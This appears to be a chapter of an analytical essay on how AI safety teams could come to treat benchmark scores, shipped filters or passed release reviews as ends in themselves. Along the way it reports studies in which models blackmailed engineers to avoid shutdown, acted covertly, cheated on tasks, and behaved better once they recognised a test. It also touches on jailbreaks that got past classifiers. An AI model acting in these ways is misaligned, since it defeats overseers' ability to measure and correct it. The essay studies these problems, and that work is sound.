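| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability | Variation left over |
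| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI that outperforms people) | 0.89 | 21% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 32% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 34% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 38% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 | 89% |
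| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −0.31 | 90% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | 55% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | 23% |

The last column is one minus the square of the correlation, which is the share of variance in scores that capability doesn't explain. At a correlation of 0.9, that share would be 1 − 0.81, or 19%, and it would include measurement error as well as any effect of the safety team's work. The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so QuALITY and ETHICS correlated more strongly with general ability than the ability tests typically did with each other.

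About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability in this way. A team judged by one of them could report progress just by waiting for the next model. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and they don't think it requires bad intentions. They note that Google DeepMind had reported one version of the bias test BBQ as a safety measure, although the test's creators included that version only to check ordinary question answering. Scores on that version had a 0.77 correlation with capability.

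Sometimes a benchmark measures the wrong thing because of its scoring formula. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Suppose one model is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, gives the first model 0.09 and the second 0.24, because it mixes calibration with accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy across chat models. When they used a formula that isolates calibration error, the correlation fell to 0.20.

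A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. More capable models may really repeat fewer falsehoods, which is good for their users even if the safety team deserves no credit. The correlations also come from models that vary widely in ability, from one with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of early 2024. A safety manager usually compares models that are closer in ability. If the spread in ability shrank to a third and everything else stayed the same, a correlation of 0.9 would fall to about 0.57, because the variance explained by ability would drop from 0.81 to 0.09 while the other 0.19 remained.

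These models are now several generations old, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest. In 2025, Ren and other researchers followed up with MASK, a benchmark designed to measure honesty separately from knowledge. It uses neutral questions to find out what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else, so ignorance doesn't count as lying. Better design can therefore deal with much of this problem, but it doesn't stop a developer from training on the test.

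### Training on cases like the test

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this. The researchers first tried the obvious approach of generating thousands of similar dilemmas and training Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the AI did not misbehave. They measured the model's average rate of misaligned behavior across three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

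| Training data | Amount (a token is a word or part of one) | Misaligned behavior on the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that avoid the bait | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also reason about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

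The last two methods do equally well on the test, but Anthropic also had a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misalignment on the audit, while the model trained to give advice did best of those compared. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on test-like cases is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

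Something similar happened in models that Anthropic released. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on these imitation dilemmas and reached a blackmail rate near zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't train on them, scored 0% on the same family of tests. Yet in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in other ways, but it supports the same conclusion.

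The advice data needed only about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of imitation dilemmas. In the Texas schools, much depended on whether it was easier to raise the pass rate by teaching students or by exempting them. Here, the method that improved the model more broadly was also easier to run, once someone had found it. But finding it took many experiments, and a team that cared only about the test could have stopped at 1%.

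### How a held-out audit wears out

Anthropic's held-out audit, which played no part in the training, revealed the gap. But even a held-out audit loses value with use, because the team learns which training methods do well on it. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good methods, and each audit result has a random error with a standard deviation of two percentage points (both figures are invented). On average, the best-scoring method will seem about 3.7 points better than it is. Choosing a method by its audit score has much the same effect as training on the audit, on a smaller scale. The usual remedy is to check the chosen method on an audit that nobody has used before.

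This will matter more as AI systems take over the experiments, because testing 1,000 methods instead of 20 increases the same illusion to about 6.5 points. Anthropic has already had AI agents propose training changes for ten kinds of alignment failure. It cautions that tests such as Petri, its automated auditing tool, are "only proxies for real-world misalignment", and says it didn't check whether the gains survive extensive further training. The agents may well find good methods, but they can also find flaws in a test much faster than people can fix them.

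Outsiders are less able than the company to judge benchmark scores because they rarely know what a model was trained on. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks the companies report.

### Models that recognize the test

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), the best-known study of evaluation awareness, began as an attempt to train a model out of scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate. OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research taught models to reason about a set of rules against covert action before acting. On 26 tests unlike the training cases, covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably in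 an alignment test. Further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement may exist only in tests.

A made-up example shows how large the error could be. A model misbehaves 10% of the time when it classifies a situation as real and 1% of the time when it classifies it as a test. If it correctly identifies 20% of tests, its measured misbehavior rate is 8.2%. If training raises that share to 80%, the measured rate falls to 2.8%, even though the model's behavior in real use has not changed.

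In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI traced the source of o3's awareness that it was being tested. During training that was meant only to improve its abilities and included no alignment tasks, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Presumably, thinking about how a task will be graded helps a model score well, so it learns to think this way everywhere.

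Safety training didn't reliably remove the model's habit of reasoning about graders or overseers. In one scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, this reasoning fell from 54.9% at the end of the abilities training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Either the model had learned to behave well for good reasons, or it had learned not to mention the graders, and OpenAI can't yet tell which. In another scenario, where the model has a reason to underperform deliberately, the reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

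Newer models recognize tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures draw on the models' internal activity as well as their words. cheema complains, fairly, that the system card gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers need that estimate to correct the other scores. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, also found evaluation awareness in several Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

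Evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behavior. In an audit of another Claude model, quoted by Ivanov, Anthropic suppressed an internal signal that distinguishes tests from conversations, and misaligned behavior rose moderately. An outside experiment found a larger effect in Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task it could pass by cheating, and added one line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Cheating fell from 34% to 7%. With Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The experiment used a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

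OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports the opposite gap. All six models studied did worse in safety tests than when making similar decisions in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose raised its score substantially, and giving it a false purpose lowered the score. The gaps were largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

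This fits the Fable result better than it first seems to, because the added line revealed that the test was about behavior as well as announcing a test. It also suggests that a team could raise a safety score without changing the model by making the test's purpose a little more obvious, perhaps while sincerely trying to clarify the instructions.

### Asking a model what it would do

Many safety benchmarks are closer to questionnaires than to tests of behavior. One item in the TrustLLM benchmark casts the model as a babysitter and offers a choice between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that answers to such questions are poor evidence of what an agent will do.

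Asking a model whether it would copy itself to avoid being retired is a different test from putting an agent in that situation. The questionnaire describes the dilemma in a few sentences and offers two options. The agent has to notice one email about a new model among lunch plans, chat messages and a fire safety policy, and work out what it means. It may also have hundreds of possible actions, none of them labeled as wrong. Even a model that answers the questionnaire sincerely may not be able to predict what it would do as an agent.

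Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary, and Anthropic's experience partly supports them. Nearly all of Claude 4's training to be harmless consisted of chats without tools, which Kutasov and colleagues think is why the model behaved badly when it could act. But the advice data that later improved its actions also consisted only of chats. So how a model talks about dilemmas has some connection to what it does in them, but a high score on a questionnaire is weak evidence that the connection holds for a particular agent.

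### Whether scores already decide things

The clearest case of a score used in place of a judgment about safety comes from xAI, the developer of Grok. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 made MASK its test for the risk of losing control of a model, and required a dishonesty rate below 50% for release. MASK puts models under pressure to lie, so a model that lied in 49% of the test cases might lie less often in ordinary conversations, but it is still hard to see why a model that dishonest should count as under control.

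The threshold isn't quite a case of goal displacement, however, because a team that had adopted the score as its goal would keep trying to lower it, while a limit this generous might require no work at all. The framework instead replaces the very hard question the company ought to ask before a release, whether a model might escape human control, with an easy one. MASK is a better choice than most benchmarks by the standards of Ren and colleagues, since it tries to separate honesty from ability, but it wasn't designed to determine whether a model is safe to release.

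A company's response when a test stops being informative is better evidence about its goals. A test is saturated when new models score so close to the limit that it can't distinguish them. A company whose real goal was the score would treat this as a success. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 instead says that the model had saturated most of the automated tests of whether it could do AI research by itself, so they could no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could soon replace a junior researcher. Those employees had a stake in the launch, so they were not ideal judges, but the company did acknowledge that the old tests no longer worked.

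Anthropic has also declined to publicize good scores. It withheld the full results of Claude Haiku 4.5's blackmail tests because the model had clearly recognized the tests, according to the system card quoted in Willison (2025). The low rates would have looked good in the card, and few readers could have objected. Sonnet 4.5 also recognized the tests. These two were the only released models that Anthropic had trained on imitation dilemmas, and perhaps that training helped them recognize the tests.

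*Teaching Claude Why* is stronger evidence against displacement. Anthropic had a method that brought the score close to zero, kept checking whether the improvement was real, found that it mostly wasn't, and published the result. Although the publication was arguably itself a countable output and good for the company's reputation, it also gave critics a reason to distrust two Claude models, which a team working for its scores would have avoided. Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview included a section on contamination and "Goodharting", the risk that training had spoiled its own measures.

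Incidents also sometimes seem to outweigh scores. After AI models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In July 2026, OpenAI described how a model built to work for very long periods had failed in ways that existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring before restoring limited access. These are the companies' own accounts, and companies are more likely to write about warnings they took seriously than about those they didn't.

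### The case for benchmarks

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) gives the main argument for benchmarks: "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it." A team without benchmarks would have to rely on researchers' impressions of a model, which can be wrong in ways nobody else can check. A fixed test lets people compare this year's model with last year's, or one training method with another. Without the blackmail test, Anthropic might not have realized how poorly its chat training had prepared Claude to act as an agent.

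Scores can also improve along with real behavior. When OpenAI built tests from the long-running model's failures, it found that doing better on them led to safer behavior in use. Such a result would weaken the strong version of the fourth premise, though OpenAI's account is brief and concerns one episode. These tests plausibly work better than invented dilemmas because they are based on things that models really did.

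OpenAI is also trying to make tests harder for models to recognize. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which a new model continues real conversations from partway through, with identifying details removed. The model sees what it would see in ordinary use, so it has less reason to suspect a test. OpenAI says the method has already exposed blind spots in its traditional tests and informed decisions about releases. However, replayed conversations reveal little about dangers that haven't come up in any conversation. If a model would help seize control of a company's computers only when it had a real chance of succeeding, it would look safe in almost all of them.

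The sensible response to bad benchmarks is usually to build better ones and withhold some of them from the people who train the models. Ren and colleagues suggest reporting each new safety benchmark's correlation with general ability. Companies could also report how much a score changes when a model has information about the test's purpose, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Neither would take much effort, and both would make a misleading score harder to mistake for progress.

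### How likely displacement is

Scores are more likely than papers to become a safety team's working goal. They arrive weekly instead of yearly, they affect launches, and a team can improve a score without persuading anyone outside the team. The risk is highest for teams whose daily job is to train a model until some rate of bad behavior falls. Teams that build tests are less at risk, because a test that finds nothing wrong does little for their reputation.

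The public record doesn't show a team at OpenAI or Anthropic that has replaced its mission with a benchmark score. In several cases, people at these companies distrusted a good result and said so. As a rough guess, there is a 15% to 20% chance that a safety team at a given frontier company will, within the next few years, knowingly keep relying on a test that no longer tracks risk because the score looks good. It is considerably more likely than not that safety work will concentrate on failures that already have a test, while failures that nobody knows how to score get too little attention. Held-out audits offer little protection against this, because an audit also has to test for something specific.

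## Shipped mitigations and passed reviews as the working goal

Unlike most research, mitigations and reviews usually have to be ready by a launch date. Both can do more good than a paper or a benchmark score, since a filter blocks real requests and a review can hold back a model. But a team could come to judge its work by how many filters it installed, or treat getting the next model approved as the whole job.

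### How a filter works

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are probably the best-documented filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how they are built. The builders first list what the filter should block, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, and what it should allow, such as ordinary chemistry homework. A language model uses this list to generate many sample requests and answers, including translations and disguised versions. The builders then train classifiers on these samples to distinguish content that should be blocked from content that should be allowed.

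The classifier that reads the model's answers updates its score as the model writes, so it can cut off an answer partway through. In Anthropic's plans of October 2024, these classifiers were one of four layers. The others were slower monitoring of finished conversations, a procedure for quickly patching new jailbreaks, and access controls that give vetted users different safeguards.

The builders also have to choose how suspicious a request must look before the filter blocks it. A stricter filter stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests, such as students' questions. Sharma and colleagues reported that their filter cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusing an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and using about 24% more computing power. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Within a week, four people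 got past all eight levels, and at least one of them used a single trick that worked on every level.

A 4.4% success rate doesn't mean that 95.6% of determined attackers will fail, since they can keep trying. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its safeguards used several kinds of evidence, including attacks by people, automated tests and how quickly the company responded to new jailbreaks. It also included preliminary results from a trial of how much a recently discovered jailbreak would help someone. The trial comes closer to measuring what matters, because an attacker who gets a few correct but useless paragraphs past the filter is no nearer to a weapon.

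### What the counts leave out

The number of blocked requests is easy to report but is a poor measure of protection. Suppose, using invented figures, that users send a model 10 million requests a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A filter catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest, so it blocks about 40,000 harmless requests and nine or ten dangerous ones. If the filter got worse and caught only half the dangerous requests, the daily total would fall from about 40,010 to 40,005, and nobody would notice. Making the filter needlessly strict would raise the total by thousands.

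Counting launches has a different problem: the count doesn't show whether a new filter adds a lot of protection or hardly any. If a company shipped four layers that each missed 10% of attacks, and they failed independently, only one attack in 10,000 would get through. But if 1% of attacks used a trick that beats all four layers, at least one in 100 would get through.

A mitigation can also run in only some places. Before the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, OpenAI already monitored its models' internal use and its largest reinforcement learning runs. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this monitoring did not cover all training and other runs in which models could use tools. Someone listing the company's mitigations that spring could still truthfully have included monitoring. OpenAI has since made it mandatory for all reinforcement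 learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models above a certain capability level. It estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which suggests that the monitoring is not purely for show.

### Facebook's figures on hate speech

Facebook had a similar problem with hate speech. For years it publicized its proactive rate, the share of removed hate speech that its own systems had found before any user complained. The rate rose from 23.6% when the company began reporting it to over 97% in 2021. But in March of that year, Facebook employees estimated that its automated systems removed posts accounting for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech on the platform, according to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reported on in October.

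Both figures can be right because they have different denominators. Suppose people write 10,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 400, of which its systems found 388 before users reported them. The proactive rate is 97%, but 96% of the hateful posts are still up. If Facebook made complaining so tedious that nobody reported the other 12, it would remove fewer posts and its proactive rate would rise to 100%. The Journal reported that Facebook had cut the time its reviewers spent on users' complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints.

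Facebook replied that the low estimate covered only removals by automated systems and left out other measures, such as showing suspect posts to fewer people. Guy Rosen, a vice president, argued against focusing on removals. He preferred prevalence, the share of all views that are views of hate speech, which Facebook put at about five in 10,000, down by almost half over three quarters. This is a fairly good reply, because prevalence is much closer to what users experience, and hiding a post from nearly everyone achieves most of what removing it would. However, Facebook measured prevalence itself, and a low average can conceal a country or language in which hate speech is common.

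AI companies can't use Facebook's better measure, random sampling, for the most dangerous requests because those requests are too rare. A random sample of 10,000 views on Facebook would contain about five views of hate speech, enough to start estimating how common it is. In the invented example above, one request in a million is dangerous, so a sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of containing one. Companies therefore have to rely on people who deliberately attack the filter to test it. A safety team that reported the number of blocked requests instead would be repeating Facebook's mistake.

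### Anthropic's pause and delay in November 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Some launches were delayed as a result.

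This is among the best evidence that shipped mitigations haven't become the goal at Anthropic. The company already had filters in its products, and installing the same ones on the next model would have added to any count of mitigations. Instead, somebody decided that the filters weren't good enough and persuaded the company to give up some sales. It isn't clear whether that person worked on a safety team. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could see what the standard was and whether Anthropic had set it before testing the filters.

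Amodei also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that the company could extend it if its progress by January was unsatisfactory.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect of delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks while other research continued. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to develop further ones. The group expects this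 to matter more if the company keeps doing it, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

The two or three days don't measure everything the delay might achieve. If Anthropic's staff spend the six weeks fixing security flaws, the next model could be safer even if it arrives almost as soon as it would have without the delay. But people can also count a delay in weeks, and that count is a poor guide to how much the delay improves safety.

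A public delay may not hurt the company much. Nolan reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, so the jump doesn't prove that investors like caution. But Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for, and that customers and the media sometimes respond in the same way. A delay that wins goodwill still slows the release, and it is probably better for companies to compete over caution than over speed. But the less a delay hurts the company, the less we can infer from it about the company's goals.

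### From capability test to release

Frontier companies differ in the details, but a release review goes roughly like this.

1. The company decides which abilities would be dangerous and sets thresholds for them, such as being able to give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon.
2. Staff test the new model with question sets, practical tasks and attempts by experts to draw out its full ability.
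3. They compare the results with the thresholds.
4. If the model may have reached a threshold, staff add the safeguards that the framework requires and test those too.
5. An internal group examines the evidence and advises the executives, who decide whether to launch. The company then publishes the system card.

The third step is harder than it looks. Under the policy Anthropic followed in 2025, a model needed stricter safeguards if it had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below one. The rule rightly required the company to show that a model did not need the stricter safeguards. But the outcome depended heavily on what counted as "sufficiently far", which a team under pressure could interpret generously without writing anything false.

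Because the same company writes the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether the model passes, the rules need to be precise enough for someone else to notice a breach.

### How demanding the frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

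| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practice of any company, combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, for instance with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25% on saying how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks use words like "severe" without defining them, and say only that the company "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. It is often unclear who makes the final decision or could veto a launch. A promise to consider something is hard to break, so a company with such a framework could pass all its own reviews whatever it did.

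The low scores don't show that the companies are careless, because Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Aviation has also had decades to learn from its crashes. A company could even score three times the median by copying paragraphs from its competitors, without making any model safer. But the vagueness matters to the prediction about safety teams, because if the rules were strict, a team that cared only about passing would still have to do much of the work of preventing catastrophe.

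### Why a high pass rate proves nothing

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of the models that come up for review are too dangerous to release, and that a good review catches 90% of these and never stops a safe model. This review would pass 95.5% of models and have a 40% chance of passing 20 in a row. A review that never stops anything would also pass 20 in a row, so someone who sees only the results can hardly tell the two apart.

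An effective review can lead to every model passing. Engineers who know that a model will fail without a better filter will build the filter first, much as most drivers make sure their brakes work before a car's annual inspection. The review then makes the model safer without ever rejecting one. But a model could also pass because engineers trained it on something resembling the tests, or defined a threshold so that no current model reaches it.

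Knowing what happened between the first test and the approval would be more informative. If the staff found serious problems, delayed the launch and changed the safeguards, the pass is meaningful. If every model passes on schedule at the first attempt, either the models are very safe or the review is very easy to pass.

### Audits and compliance reviews

Companies can also ask outsiders to check whether they followed their safety frameworks. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, argue that such reviews would probably lead companies to keep their commitments more often. They cite research from other fields in which employees did better work when they expected an audit, and sometimes told auditors about problems they had kept from senior management.

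But a compliance review checks whether the company followed its framework, not whether the framework is any good. A company that complies perfectly with weak rules gets a clean report, which may give the public a false sense of security. Homewood and colleagues also note that some commitments are hard to measure and that employees may censor themselves in front of reviewers. In the most minimal version they describe, an accounting firm looks at documents such as organization charts, the company announces that a review took place, and the findings don't delay any of the company's actions. In the most comprehensive version, reviewers also examine the company's technical systems, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

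The minimal version is close to what the accounting scholar Michael Power criticized in *The Audit Society* (1997). Power argued that auditors often check whether an organization has a system for controlling its work, instead of checking the work. Organizations respond by adding procedures and keeping better records, which makes them easier to audit but may not make them better at their jobs. The same could happen to a safety team if each review required more documentation than the last, because the people writing it are often those who would otherwise be looking for dangers.

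Who hires the auditor also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this for a random half of the factories. Their auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central pool, and knew that others would recheck some of the readings. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported a suspicious number of factories just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new one were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories polluted less.

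Encouragingly, this shows that a better-designed audit can change what an organization does as well as what it reports. But unlike pollution, the risk from a future AI model is not easy to measure again. An AI company can also usually choose which evaluators to admit, though some evaluators, such as the embedded assessors that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted in 2026, now see much more than organization charts.

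### Less time for testing

When a launch date is fixed and the model is late, testing is one of the few things left to shorten. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its staff.

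In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that people testing OpenAI's new models sometimes had only days. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. This is probably partly right, because a computer can run in an afternoon a set of questions that once took people weeks. But it can't as easily replace an expert who spends two months getting to know a model.

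A shorter test also makes a pass more likely. Suppose a model has a serious flaw and testers have a 2% chance of finding it each day (an invented figure). They would have a 13% chance of finding it in a week and a 97% chance in six months. A company that cut its testing from six months to a week would see far fewer models fail, and an executive who looked only at the pass rate might credit the safety team with an improvement.

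Rushed testing doesn't by itself show that a team's goal has changed, since the testers may have asked for more time. But it limits what they can do, and a team that gets one week for every model will eventually design its tests to fit into a week.

### Commitments that change before they bind

Companies can also change their own rules. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the extra days had produced better evaluations and that it wanted to avoid rushing. This is reasonable, and few companies would have disclosed such a short delay. But a longer interval is also easier to meet, so a company's compliance record can improve without any change in safety.

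In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to. Anthropic called the revision minor. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed to another change. In 2023, the company had promised to define its next level of safeguards by the time it reached the current one, but its May 2025 policy contained no public definition. A spokesperson replied, in effect, that the 2023 policy was out of date.

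OpenAI also loosened its framework. It had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 version allowed OpenAI to consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards, and even a "critical" one if a rival had already released a similar model.

The largest change came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic's policy implied that it would pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The company dropped this commitment in version 3.0 and turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish regular reports on the risk from its models, along with a list of safety goals and its progress on each.

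Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests had been much less conclusive than it had expected. By then its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results, and more powerful models came out before such studies were finished. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. And some of the later safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable states, might be impossible for one company.

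Anthropic also says it could have defined the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. That would have been a clear case of goal displacement, because the company would have kept passing a review that no longer served its purpose. Anthropic was more honest than that, but a model that would once have had to wait for stronger safeguards may no longer have to.

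In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, discuss a further reason for the change. Under the old policy, if Anthropic found that a model had crossed a high threshold, it would have had to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, so it had an incentive not to find that. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it makes the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely, but they came to view it more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company won't keep. One of their remaining complaints is that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

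If a bad result in a safety review stops a launch, everyone involved has a strong reason to avoid getting one. Staff can be candid if the result only adds a paragraph to a report, but then the review protects nobody unless an executive reads the paragraph and acts on it. Independent testers would ease the problem because the people who find the danger would not be the ones harmed by the delay.

### Reviews that stopped something

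OpenAI's framework did constrain the company in August 2026. On August 7, OpenAI said it was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. Fortune (2026) noted that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that threshold, and that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development for safety reasons.

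OpenAI attributed the pause to preliminary evidence that Astra *may* meet the "Critical" threshold and to the break-in at Hugging Face. Some reports went further and said the pause followed a "Critical" rating. It was also only a partial pause, since smaller training runs continued. Even so, the review worked as it should, because it led to action when OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had met the threshold, and OpenAI says the new security requirements caused great cost and delay.

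The effect of the review is hard to separate from that of the incident, which had embarrassed the company a month earlier. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident. The Astra result might have led to the same pause without it, but no similar pause had happened before.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. The company wants its rules to cover training as well as release, and the Hugging Face incident gave it good reason to extend them. But now that the framework has stopped the company for the first time, OpenAI also has a new motive to soften it, and the new version will be better evidence about OpenAI's goals than the pause was.

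Anthropic, by contrast, said that month that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On September 1, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had paused some training and moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old job. This was a serious use of staff, but the criteria also act as a small review, which engineers who want to return to building products have every reason to pass quickly.

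One company paused twice within a few months despite having dropped its commitment to pause, and another that had kept such a commitment honored it at least in part. The incidents of that summer and the judgment of the people in charge seem to explain more of this than written rules do.

### Which is the likelier substitute

Passed reviews are more likely than shipped mitigations to become a safety team's working goal. People try to break filters against known misuse, and when they succeed, the team hears about it, sometimes within days. Customers also complain about filters that block too much, so a team can't keep adding filters just to raise the count. A team that cared only about shipping good filters would still prevent some harm. The main danger is that it would neglect risks that nobody knows how to build a filter for.

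A passed review gets no comparable test afterward. If a dangerous model passes and nothing happens, the review looks the same as it would if the model had been safe. The team also helps write the rules it has to satisfy, and nearly everyone else at the company wants the model to pass.

Release deadlines make this worse by forcing a yes-or-no decision on a particular day. A researcher who is unsure whether a model is dangerous can usually say so in a paper, but a reviewer with the same doubt on launch day has to either delay the model or approve it. A delay immediately creates problems for colleagues the reviewer knows. When this happens every few weeks, even a conscientious team may start the next review by asking what it needs to approve the model.

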